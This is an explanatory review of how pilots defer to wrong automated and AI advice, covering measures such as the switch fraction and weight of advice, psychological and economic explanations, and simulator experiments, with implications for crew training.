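# Pilots and wrong AI advice: evidence on agreement, changed judgement and over-weighting, and what it means for crew training

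## Advice systems in the cockpit and three measures of deference

Automation bias is the use of a machine's output instead of checking the other available information. Researchers first studied it in aviation, where crews have worked for decades with instruments that compute an answer and show it to the pilot. Most of these instruments are nearly always right, and pilots who follow them usually do better than those who don't, which makes the exceptions hard to catch. A pilot may accept a wrong recommendation (measured by the wrong-advice agreement rate), give up a sound judgement because the machine's differs (the switch fraction), or move an estimate further towards the machine's figure than that figure deserves (the weight of advice). Researchers measure these behaviours separately, and the same pilot can look cautious on one measure and credulous on another.

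### Commands, recommendations and highlights

Some advice systems have been in cockpits so long that pilots hardly think of them as advisers. The flight director uses bars on the main flight display to show the pilot which pitch and bank to fly. The collision-avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft by their transponder signals and orders a climb or descent when one comes dangerously close. The take-off performance calculator, often a tablet app, uses the aircraft's weight, runway, wind and temperature entered by the crew to calculate a thrust setting and the speeds for the take-off run.

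These systems leave the pilot very different amounts of discretion. The flight director and the collision-avoidance system give commands. Crews must follow a collision-avoidance command within seconds, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, so compliance is not a sign of misplaced deference. The take-off calculator gives recommendations that the crew has time to compare with a rough expectation. They have good reason to do so, because a correct calculation from a mistyped weight still produces the wrong speeds. The calculator is therefore a decision aid in the full sense, a system that recommends an action or assesses options and leaves the decision to a person.

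*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) describes two ways of helping a crew with a diversion, which means landing at an airport other than the planned destination. In the usual design, the AI recommends an airport and the pilots accept or overrule it. In the alternative, the AI recommends nothing and only highlights possible limitations at each surrounding airport, in a continuously updated table of facts about them. The reasoning behind the second design is that pilots' main difficulty in a diversion is gathering and combining information from several places, so the aid helps with that and leaves the choice to them. The two designs can still overlap, because a table with warnings against every airport but one comes very close to a recommendation.

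### AI advisers in late 2026

AI systems that weigh up options for a crew are, for now, mostly demonstrators and announced products. The closest to the diversion problem is the Intelligent Pilot Assistance System, a demonstrator that concluded a four-year German Aerospace Center (DLR) project on people and AI in aviation. According to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), it supports crews when time is short, for example in choosing another route or a suitable alternate airport.

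FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews organise operational information, compare options and identify uncertainty. In September 2026 it was one of ten finalists, from 50 entries, in a contest run by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which is still writing its rules for such systems. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, quotes the company's assurance that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". This describes who has the authority to decide, but not how often pilots will go against the system's advice.

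Aircraft makers also plan to use AI to assist pilots. In October 2026, SyberJet announced an AI assistant called SyberPilot as part of a new flight deck for light jets. Flight tests are due in 2027, and the company aims to have the first aircraft certified in 2032, as Ryan reported in *SyberJet Unveils AI-Assisted Cockpit System* (2026). The automation is meant for single-pilot operations, where no second pilot can question the advice. Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026, with documentation and pilot assistance as the initial targets, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*.

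In *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, Siff (2026) counts more than a dozen companies working on AI-related products for the cockpit, and some products for private and light aircraft are already on the market. Many of these products do a narrower job than weighing options, or a different one. Daedalean's PilotEye detects hazards by camera to help avoid collisions. Merlin Pilot acts as a virtual safety pilot, with autonomous flight as a later aim. Air-Guardian, a research system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tracks the pilot's eyes and assists when attention wavers, according to MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond*.

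AI tools have arrived faster on the ground than in the cockpit. In October 2026, Jeppesen ForeFlight, whose flight-planning software many pilots carry, released the first of hundreds of planned AI agents to its commercial customers (Daleo, 2026, *Jeppesen Brings AI Agents to ForeFlight*). According to Ryan (2026, *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations*), the first agents help with crew scheduling and managing disruptions, so their first users are airline operations staff, not pilots in flight.

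### Omission and commission errors

The psychologist Linda Skitka, working with NASA researchers on automation bias in the 1990s, distinguished two kinds of error. An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the automated system did not report it, as when a crew overlooks a fuel leak because no alert sounded. A commission error occurs when a person acts on a wrong automated recommendation even though other available information contradicts it, as when a crew shuts down a healthy engine on a false fire warning while the engine's gauges read normal.

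The words "would have contradicted" cover both a pilot who never looked at the gauges and one who looked and believed the warning anyway. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, attributes both kinds of error to a shortcut in which people take the machine's cue instead of looking for information and thinking it through. That account fits the first pilot better than the second, and the causes of deference need separate treatment.

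Under this definition, following wrong advice is a commission error only if the crew could have found evidence against it. If an aid recommends an airport whose runway closed ten minutes ago, and nothing in the cockpit could have revealed the closure, a crew that goes there has not made a commission error. An experiment on commission errors therefore has to put contrary evidence where the pilot can find it.

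### Agreement with wrong advice

The simplest measure is the share of wrong-advice cases in which the person's final decision matched the advice. Researchers need only the final decision to calculate this wrong-advice agreement rate, so they can get it from almost any experiment and from some operational records.

Taken alone, the rate at which pilots agree with wrong advice overstates the aid's influence, because diversions are hard and pilots may choose the same wrong airport without the aid. Suppose an aid recommends the wrong airport in ten cases and pilots choose that airport in six, a rate of 0.6. If similar pilots with no aid choose it in four of the ten cases, the aid accounts for two extra errors. The comparison has to count only the unaided errors that match the aid's wrong recommendation. With only two airports to choose from, every unaided error matches, but with five, an unaided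 pilot can choose a wrong airport that the aid did not recommend.

Skitka, in *Automation*, had an unaided baseline for missed events but not for wrong directives followed. Students monitored gauges and a map in a simplified flight task, some with an automated monitor and some without. The monitor failed to announce six events. Aided participants missed 2.44 of the six on average, and unaided participants missed 0.18. This difference is strong evidence that the aid caused the misses, because both groups faced the same events. The monitor also gave six wrong directives, and aided participants followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the other instruments were always accurate. Skitka did not compare these commission errors with the unaided group's performance, arguing that such errors are logically possible only where an aid exists. The missing comparison matters little in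 a task like this, because hardly anyone would press a button at random without a prompt. But the argument does not apply to diversions, where unaided pilots also make poor choices.

An agreement rate that pools right and wrong advice misleads in another way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how to present AI advice that draws on several kinds of data, the AI was right in 75% of trials and participants followed it in 69.5%, which looks like sensible reliance. But they overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%. Wrong advice appeared in 25% of trials, so participants accepted it about 61% of the time. They relied too much on wrong advice and too little on correct advice in the same session, which the overall agreement rate does not show.

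### The switch fraction

To see whether advice changed somebody's mind, a researcher has to know what the person thought beforehand. Experiments therefore often ask for a first answer, then show the advice, then ask for a final answer. The switch fraction takes only the cases in which the first answer differed from the advice. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give the usual formula:

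switch fraction = decisions switched to match the advice ÷ decisions with initial disagreement

For example, a pilot might first disagree with the aid in 8 cases. The aid is right in 5 of them, and the pilot switches in 4 of those. In the other 3, the aid is wrong and the pilot's first answer is right, but the pilot switches in 2. The switch fraction is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. Whether that is good or bad depends on which cases the aid got right. Here, the pilot took correct advice in 4 of 5 cases but kept a correct answer in only 1 of 3.

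Several studies therefore report those two shares separately. He et al. call them relative positive AI reliance (here 0.8) and relative positive self-reliance (here 0.33). *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses their complements: over-reliance is the share of wrong-advice cases in which the person switched (here 2 of 3), and under-reliance is the share of right-advice cases in which the person did not switch (here 1 of 5).

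It is worth following the example to the end. Before seeing the advice, the pilot had 3 of the 8 cases right. Afterwards the pilot has 5 right, four from good switches and one from a good refusal. The aid has clearly helped. But a pilot who switched every single time would also have ended with 5, because the aid was right in 5. All the weighing of when to trust the machine and when not to has added nothing to the score, which neither the switch fraction nor the improvement from 3 to 5 reveals. (Eight cases are of course far too few to judge a real pilot by; one different decision would move the self-reliance figure from 0.33 to 0.67 or to zero.)

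### Weight of advice

Many cockpit judgements are quantities: how much fuel to load, how long a delay will last, how much runway the landing will need. With a quantity a pilot can move part of the way. The weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a pilot first estimates 2,400 kg of fuel, the aid advises 3,200 kg and the pilot settles on 3,000 kg, the weight is 600 ÷ 800, or 0.75. A pilot who stays at 2,400 kg scores 0, and one who takes the aid's figure scores 1.

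The ratio is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice, because the formula divides by zero. It is also unstable when the two are close, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out. A pilot who first estimates 2,400 kg, sees advice of 2,420 kg and rounds up to 2,450 kg scores 2.5, though the pilot probably wasn't reacting to the advice at all. The ratio falls below zero when the person moves away from the advice. Researchers often clip values outside the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists with an AI aid, that this can mask the true extent of the effect.

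They also discuss an alternative that always stays between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice, but it ignores direction. With the fuel figures above, a final estimate of 3,000 kg scores 0.75, and so does 3,600 kg, which overshoots the advice by 400 kg. A pilot who moves away from the advice, down to 2,000 kg, scores 0.25, the same as one who moves a quarter of the way towards it. The original formula gives the pilot who moved away −0.5, and the negative sign shows the direction.

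A weight of 0.75 tells us how much the pilot moved, and nothing yet about whether that was too much. For that we need a benchmark, and the simplest one comes from statistics. Suppose that the pilot's errors and the aid's errors are independent and that neither is biased, so that each set averages out to zero. Write P for the variance of the pilot's errors (the average squared error) and A for the variance of the aid's. A final estimate that puts weight w on the advice has an error variance of (1 − w)²P + w²A. This is smallest when

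w = P ÷ (P + A)

If the pilot and the aid are equally accurate, the best weight for the aid's advice is 0.5. If the aid's typical error is half the pilot's, its variance is a quarter of the pilot's and the best weight is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. So the pilot who gave the advice a weight of 0.75 relied on it too much in the first case and slightly too little in the second.

The size of the mistake also varies with the aid's accuracy. If the pilot's typical error is 200 kg and the aid is equally accurate, a weight of 0.5 on its advice reduces the typical error to about 141 kg, and a weight of 0.75 reduces it to about 158 kg. At 0.75 the pilot relies too much on the aid but still does better than by ignoring it. If the aid's typical error is 100 kg, the best weight gives a typical error of about 89 kg and 0.75 gives about 90 kg, a difference nobody would notice in an aircraft.

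The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from people's behaviour how precise they seem to think the advice is. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* converts a weight w into the ratio w ÷ (1 − w), which for 0.75 is 3. The pilot acted as if the aid were three times as precise as the pilot's own judgement, meaning that its error variance was a third of the pilot's. Anyone with records of the aid's errors and the pilot's can check whether it was.

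Researchers often use a weight of 0.5 as the standard of rational advice-taking. Rosbach and colleagues cite it on the condition that the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's first estimate. That independence is doubtful in a cockpit, because the pilot and the aid may both have used the same wind forecast. If the forecast is wrong, both will be wrong in the same direction. If the aid's typical error is half the pilot's, the best weight on its advice is 0.8 when their errors are independent. It rises to 1 when their errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the pilot's figure then adds nothing useful.

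Landing with too little fuel is far worse than carrying too much, so a pilot who leans towards the higher of two figures may simply be prudent. Here the aid's figure was the higher one, so leaning towards it could reflect either prudence or deference. An experimenter can distinguish the two by making the advice higher than the pilot's estimate in half the cases and lower in the rest.

Finally, the benchmark describes an average over many cases. A pilot who can see a thunderstorm that is not yet in the aid's data should give the aid's advice less weight on that flight, however good its record. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's accuracy in the situation at hand, so a single average weight cannot show whether a pilot's trust is calibrated.

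### Why the measures diverge

A pilot who already held the wrong view can agree with wrong advice without switching. Suppose the researchers had recorded first answers for the ten wrong recommendations. In four cases, the pilots had already chosen the wrong airport before the aid named it, and they kept that choice. In the other six, they had chosen correctly, but they switched in two. The wrong-advice agreement rate covers all ten cases and is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. The switch fraction covers only the six cases in which the pilots were first correct and is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33.

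*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, lays out the possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. For a choice between two options, the relevant combinations are used in the two measures as follows.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | In the wrong-advice agreement rate | In the switch fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Agreement | Switch |
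| Right | Wrong | Right | No agreement | No switch |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Agreement | Left out |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Left out | Switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Left out | No switch |

People could also abandon an answer that the aid shares, but they almost never do, as *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) found.

The third row is disputed. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that follow an older convention, which counts it as over-reliance, and ten that follow a newer one, which gives it no label because nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) takes the newer view, defining reliance only for cases in which the human's and the AI's recommendations differ. There is a good argument for that, but wrong advice that matches a pilot's first judgement is not always harmless. The pilot might have kept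 looking and found the mistake if the aid had not confirmed it. A comparison with unaided pilots can detect this harm, which the switch fraction misses, provided that the unaided pilots have the same time and information to reconsider.

The gap between agreement and switching is large in practice. In a study by He and colleagues, 249 participants worked on logic problems with an AI that was right two times in three. Their final answers matched its advice in 66.5% of cases on average, but their mean switch fraction was only 0.453. In one task of *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which gave people advice from several AIs at once, mean agreement fell from 0.94 when the AIs were unanimous to 0.85 under one pattern of divided advice, while the switch fraction fell from 0.67 to 0.38. Measuring only agreement would have made the division among the AIs seem to matter little.

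Numerical estimates have the same problem. A final estimate close to the advice may mean that the person moved a long way towards it, or started close to it and never moved. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) uses this ambiguity to argue for the weight of advice, which is high in the first case and low in the second.

The switch fraction and the weight of advice can be calculated only when people answer before seeing the advice, and pilots seldom do so in the cockpit. A flight director shows its bars continuously, and nobody asks the pilot to judge the pitch first. In 20 of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered first and revised afterwards. Asking for a first answer may itself change behaviour because it makes people think before they see the advice, and designers use it to reduce over-reliance. A switch fraction from such an experiment may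 therefore understate how far the same people would defer in ordinary use.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a method for experiments that did not record first answers. It compares an aided group with an unaided one, case by case, and divides the rise in agreement with the advice by the largest rise possible. In the diversion example, unaided pilots chose the wrong airport in 40% of cases and aided pilots in 60%. The rise is 20 points out of a possible 60, or 0.33, the same as the switch fraction calculated from the first answers. The two figures match because the unaided group was wrong exactly as often as the aided pilots were in their first answers, whereas real groups will differ somewhat by chance. The method also sets a case to zero whenever the aided group moved away from the advice. This rule by itself raises the average, because it keeps chance movements towards the advice but removes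 those away from it. The method can estimate how strongly a recommendation influenced pilots as a group, but an instructor still needs a pilot's first answer to tell whether that pilot gave up a correct judgement.

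## Why people defer to machine advice

Pilots may accept an aid's wrong choice of diversion airport for different reasons. One may never have opened the airport's weather report, another may have read it but believed the aid instead, and a third may have glanced at it while talking to a controller and taken nothing in. All three count equally toward the wrong-advice agreement rate, but they need different training. Psychologists have offered several explanations for deference, and economists add that skipping a check is sometimes sensible.

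### Evidence unseen or discounted

The simplest explanation is that pilots accept the advice instead of searching for information themselves. A pilot choosing an airport without an aid has to check the weather reports, runway notices and fuel figures. Once an aid has named an airport, the pilot has an answer and stops searching before finding anything that contradicts it. Skitka calls this a short-circuited analysis. The rival explanation is that pilots see the contrary evidence but discount it because they believe the machine is more likely to be right. Putting that evidence in plain view should end the deference if the first explanation is correct, but not if the second is.

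Skitka tested this with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft and hearing a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed engine 1 normal and engine 2 failing. Each student chose between the computer and the gauges 18 times, as the stated reliability of each and the distance to the nearest airport varied. Choosing the computer scored +1 and choosing the gauges scored −1. The average was 0.01, and students mostly followed whichever source was described as more reliable. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear power station gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

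This is decent evidence against a general belief that computers are better than gauges, and Skitka took it as support for the short-circuited search. It is weaker evidence about cockpits, because the questions stated both reliabilities as percentages. Students only had to pick the larger number, whereas a pilot has to judge reliability from experience and may overrate the aid. Scores in the aircraft scenario also clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students tended to favour the gauges and others the computer, which the average doesn't show.

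Participants in Skitka's simulated flight task believed that about 82% of the aid's directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Overrating the aid therefore cannot explain why they deferred to it. Attitudes do seem to matter in other settings. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, and those with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its mistakes.

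The car and nuclear scenarios also revealed a preference for action, which can look like deference. When the nuclear station's computer recommended a shutdown and the gauges looked normal, the average was 0.36, towards the computer. When the gauges indicated a shutdown and the computer found nothing wrong, the average was −0.38, towards the gauges. Students sided with whichever source called for action. Günzler and Manzey, in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, describe a similar imbalance, in which people seem to accept a little uncertainty when they obey an alarm but not when they contradict it. To separate trust in the machine from a preference for action, an experiment on diversions needs to include wrong advice to continue as well as wrong advice to divert.

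### Attention under several tasks

People can also open the right information without taking it in. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave engineering students a simulated spacecraft life-support system and an aid that diagnosed its faults. Participants had to click on individual readings to check a diagnosis, so the researchers knew which readings each person had opened and for how long. Of the 18 who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

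Participants who caught the error spent much longer on readings that contradicted the aid. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual, though they would probably have slowed down if they had noticed a contradiction and then dismissed it. Manzey and colleagues concluded from these viewing times that these participants had looked at the readings without taking them in. In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation straight after the decision and asked participants what they had read. Anyone who could report the contradiction had discounted it, while a participant who had opened the readings but could not report them had not taken them in. The results suggested that both happen, as does incomplete checking.

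Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey had already put attention at the centre of an integrated model in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Complacency here means checking an automated system less than the situation requires. The model treats complacency and automation bias as products of the same process:

1. A reliable, consistent aid and a person's favourable attitude to technology create a readiness to pay less attention, which the model calls complacency potential.
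2. Circumstances such as workload, competing tasks and fatigue determine whether that readiness turns into actual inattention.
3. An inattentive person looks at the underlying data less often, or looks without processing it, and loses track of the situation.
4. If the aid is right, nothing happens. If it is wrong, the person may miss a problem or act on a bad recommendation.

When a pilot checks the aid less and the flight is uneventful, the pilot becomes more likely to check less next time. A failure of the aid has the opposite effect, and usually a stronger one. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a population of AI users who learn less from answers they did not check and record the results as better than they were, which is another reason the habit can persist. A pilot who stops checking likewise loses the best source of evidence that checking is needed.

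The model predicts more deference when other tasks compete for attention and little when watching the aid is the only job. Skitka's participants had a competing task, as they had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while monitoring the gauges. If the aid had let them shift attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but Skitka found no significant improvement. That result, from 80 students, is too weak to reject the model, but it leaves open where the spare attention went. Evidence on time pressure is also inconclusive, and Rosbach and colleagues suggest that its effect may depend on the task.

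### Advice seen first

An anchor is a figure or answer that people see first and then adjust, usually too little. Suppose two pilots would each accept any fuel load between 2,400 and 3,000 kg. One first sees the aid's figure of 3,200 kg, works down and stops at 3,000. The other starts from a usual load of 2,200 kg, works up and stops at 2,400. Their figures differ by 600 kg, even though they have the same knowledge, because each stopped at the first acceptable figure.

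When a pilot chooses between options, the equivalent is backward reasoning. Instead of collecting the facts about each airport and then comparing them, the pilot starts from the recommended airport and looks for reasons to accept it, such as weather above the minimum, a long enough runway and enough fuel to reach it. All of these may be true, but if a passenger is seriously ill, checking them won't reveal that another airport has a hospital nearby. Backward reasoning can rule out an unusable airport and still lead the pilot to accept an inferior one. In the design that Zhang and Reicherts describe, the AI only highlights limitations, so the pilot has no recommendation to reason backwards from.

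If this explanation is right, advice should influence pilots less when they have already committed to an answer, and pilots who see the advice first should open more information about the recommended airport than about the others. Whether the advice comes from a machine or a colleague should matter less than when pilots see it, since a colleague's guess can also serve as an anchor. Studies that measure the weight of advice are a poor test of this explanation because participants must give an estimate before they see the advice. A better experiment would randomly assign pilots to see the advice before or after forming a judgement and compare their final answers.

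*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's advice and still switched to wrong advice, so anchoring on the advice cannot explain every change of mind.

### Shared responsibility

People often do less when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. A related idea, diffusion of responsibility, is that each person feels less obliged to act when somebody else could. A pilot may likewise come to treat an aid as a colleague whose job is to keep watch.

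In Skitka's flight task, the more strongly the 39 participants agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility, the more omission errors (r = 0.44) and commission errors (r = 0.66) they made. These correlations are large, but participants answered the questions after the task, when someone who had just relied on the aid for an hour had good reason to say the aid was responsible for monitoring. To test whether off-loading responsibility causes errors, an experiment would have to assign the responsibility beforehand and see whether behaviour changes.

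Diffusion of responsibility can also cancel the benefit of a second pilot. If two people each miss 20% of wrong recommendations, independently of each other, both will miss only 4%. If each relaxes because the other is there and misses 45%, both will miss about 20%, no better than one careful person. Adding a second person may therefore achieve little unless someone is specifically responsible for checking. Skitka's two-person crews made no fewer errors than people working alone.

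### When skipping the check is rational

So far the explanations have treated deference as a failing. But checks take time and effort, and a rational person makes one only when

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a check catches 80% of errors, an error does 1,000 units of harm and a check takes effort equivalent to 5 of those units. If the aid is right 99% of the time, the check is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000, or 8, and the pilot should make it. If the aid is right 99.9% of the time, the check is worth 0.8 and the pilot should skip it. Checking stops being worthwhile at a reliability of about 99.4%, so better aids reduce checking even in an unbiased user.

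| Aid's reliability | Value of a check | Rational choice | Wrong final decisions | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8 | Check | 0.2% | 7 |
| 99.5% | 4 | Skip | 0.5% | 5 |
| 99.9% | 0.8 | Skip | 0.1% | 1 |

In the middle row, cutting the aid's error rate from 1% to 0.5% more than doubles the wrong final decisions, because the pilot stops checking and the rate of agreement with wrong advice rises from 20% to 100%. Passengers are worse off because they are exposed to the extra errors and save no effort. The pilot is better off, since the saved effort outweighs the extra errors, so a high rate of agreement with wrong advice does not by itself prove bias.

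*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives a more general model, in which a person receives advice, decides how much more information to buy and then acts. It measures the quality of the action separately from the cost of the information. With three or more possible states of the world, advice can make even a perfectly rational person's decisions worse on average, because it can end a search that would have turned up useful information. As advice becomes more informative, decisions can get worse before they get better, the same pattern as in the table.

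Chen and colleagues prove that advice never makes decisions worse on average when there are only two possible states. This result depends on their model's assumption that the effort of gathering information is measured by how much uncertainty it removes, so a person who is already nearly certain can get a little more reassurance with little effort. Many cockpit checks take a fixed amount of effort instead. A call to the airline's dispatcher, for example, takes about as long however confident the crew already is. When the effort is fixed, advice can make decisions worse on average even if there are only two airports to choose from.

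How much people rely on advice depends partly on how much effort it takes to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked participants to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance in harder mazes, where checking an explanation took less effort than solving the maze, but not in easy mazes, where the two took about the same effort. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to check and when a correct answer paid more. In the life-support experiment, participants checked simple faults almost completely but were less thorough with complex ones, which needed more steps.

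These results show that people adjust their checking in the right direction, but not that they check the right amount. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the best way to divide attention in a simulated flight task. The best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability did not justify looking less, but people using constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. Many other laboratory tasks are weak evidence of irrationality, because a wrong answer has almost no consequences for a student and even an easy check may not be worth the effort.

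The argument for skipping checks also weakens quickly as the stakes rise. If an error costs 100,000 instead of 1,000, checking an aid that is right 99.9% of the time is worth 80, against a cost of 5, so it's hard to justify skipping a quick check on advice that could endanger the aircraft. However, a pilot who feels only half responsible for an error that costs 1,000 will treat it as costing 500, and will stop checking even the aid that is right 99% of the time.

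The calculation also has to use the aid's reliability on the current flight. An aid that is right 99.9% of the time overall may be wrong in one case in ten when a storm is moving faster than its weather data is updated. With the original costs, a check is then worth 80 again. If the check relies on the same old weather report as the aid, it catches only 1% of the errors and is worth 1. A rational pilot therefore checks selectively, which requires knowing when the aid is likely to be wrong and which sources are independent of it.

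Limited attention also affects preparation. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) presents an economic model in which people are unprepared for situations that are improbable and call for a response unrelated to the normal one. Wrong advice from a reliable aid fits that description, so a pilot may detect the error and still have no alternative worked out.

### Telling the explanations apart

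Each explanation points to a different change that should reduce deference, and to a different kind of training.

| Explanation | Change that should reduce deference | Training it implies |
|---|---|---|
| The search stops early | Contrary evidence shown beside the advice | Search habits: which independent source to open for each kind of advice |
| The evidence is discounted | Accurate information about the aid's errors | Knowledge of the aid's limits |
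| Attention is elsewhere | Fewer competing tasks at the moment of decision | Workload management: postponing or handing over other tasks |
| The advice is an anchor | Advice shown after the pilot's own judgement | Deciding first |
| Responsibility feels shared | One named person answerable for the check | Assigned responsibility |
| Checking costs too much | Cheaper checks, or higher stakes for the person deciding | Knowing when a check is worth its cost |

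Even when an intervention works, the explanation behind it may be wrong, because most interventions change several things at once. Having pilots name an airport before they see the advice is meant to prevent anchoring, but it also makes them search for information. An experiment could separate these effects by having one group study the facts about every airport without choosing, and another choose quickly from a short summary, before both see the advice. The first group should resist wrong advice better if studying the facts is what protects people, and the second group should do better if it is committing to a choice.

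Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for such experiments. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, cites evidence that features of a task can change reliance without changing reported trust. Recordings of what pilots open, how long they look at it and what they can report afterwards come closer to showing why they defer.

Even effective training may fix only part of the problem. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey exposed some trainees to alarms that failed to sound and only told others that failures might occur. Experiencing the failures reduced omission errors, where trainees miss a fault because no alarm sounds, but had no effect on commission errors, where they accept a wrong diagnosis from the aid.

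## Experiments on wrong automated advice before AI

The first experiments on wrong automated advice date from the 1990s. The aids they tested followed rules that their designers had written, did not learn from data and could not produce arguments for their advice. The error rates found in these experiments may not hold for AI advisers, which fail in less regular ways and can produce fluent explanations for wrong answers. The experiments are still the historical basis of the subject because they tested the situation that training has to address, in which the aid is wrong and the person has the evidence to reject its advice.

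### A false engine-fire warning

In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick tested airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots normally flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the dials. The researchers planted failures that the automation did not report, which pilots could miss, and false automated reports, which pilots could act on.

One of the false alerts was for an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, a trade publication, the pilots were flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During flight preparation, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Nearly all of them still shut the engine down on the false alert. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without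 other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

So the pilots knew the right rule but did not apply it, and nearly all of them would probably have passed a written exam on engine fires. They had themselves rejected the reasoning that could justify the shutdown as a precaution, which is that a real fire is worse than a lost engine.

The simulator may have inflated the result. Pilots practise engine fires in simulators, where the warning normally starts a drill and the instructor expects a shutdown. In an aircraft, the same pilots might check more carefully before shutting down an engine. Aviation Today also describes an experiment by other researchers in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment. Simulator habits should affect both groups alike, so they cannot easily explain that gap.

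Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected but that were never there. A pilot who had shut down the healthy engine might, for example, recall a gauge reading that confirmed the fire. An instructor who asks in a debrief whether the pilot checked the other indicators may therefore get a sincere yes from someone who didn't, and a pilot who remembers checking has no reason to change the habit. Reports of contradictory evidence are more reliable, because a pilot who has followed the advice is unlikely to falsely remember a reading that conflicts with it.

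The researchers also varied how far pilots had to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. In an analysis chosen after the experiment, they grouped pilots by how accountable they said they had felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other cues, and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable causes checking, because careful pilots may tend to do both, or pilots who had just checked everything may have described themselves as accountable. If the link is causal, the lack of effect in the experiment suggests that an airline can't create the feeling simply by telling pilots they will have to answer for their decisions.

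### Gains and losses from an imperfect aid

Skitka's experiment with 80 students was much less realistic, but it could show whether people would have done better without the aid. The whole task fitted on one 14-inch screen. Besides tracking the target with the joystick, students pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on the map and another when a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't respond. Each student had two five-minute practice runs and then eight runs of a little over eight minutes, with 100 events in all.

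Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press, while the other half faced the same events without prompts. Skitka reports most of the scores below, and the rest are calculated by subtraction.

| Type of event | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid prompted correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
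| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the events where it failed, so they still did better overall. If people behaved the same way whatever the failure rate, the aid would do more harm than good only once it failed on about one event in five. But this calculation counts every mistake equally. If mistakes made when the aid failed did about twice as much damage as ordinary ones, the students would have been better off without it. Shutting down the wrong engine is far more than twice as serious as missing a call at a map marker.

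The unaided students' near-perfect record on the last twelve events looks odd, because nothing distinguished those events for them and they got only 82% of the other 88 right. The scoring probably explains the difference. When the aid gave no prompt, any button press counted as noticing the event, even if it was the wrong button. When the aid gave a wrong directive, a response counted as an error only if it matched that directive, which the unaided students had never received. The table therefore probably overstates how well people do without an aid and understates the aid's overall benefit. The comparison of missed events is fairer because the same rule applied to both groups.

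A student who followed the aid every time and did nothing else would have scored 88. The aided students averaged 88.67, so their monitoring added almost nothing to the total. They caught some of the aid's failures but lost nearly as many points on events it had announced correctly. The aid did not make the work feel easier either, as both groups rated the task equally difficult and reported the same effort.

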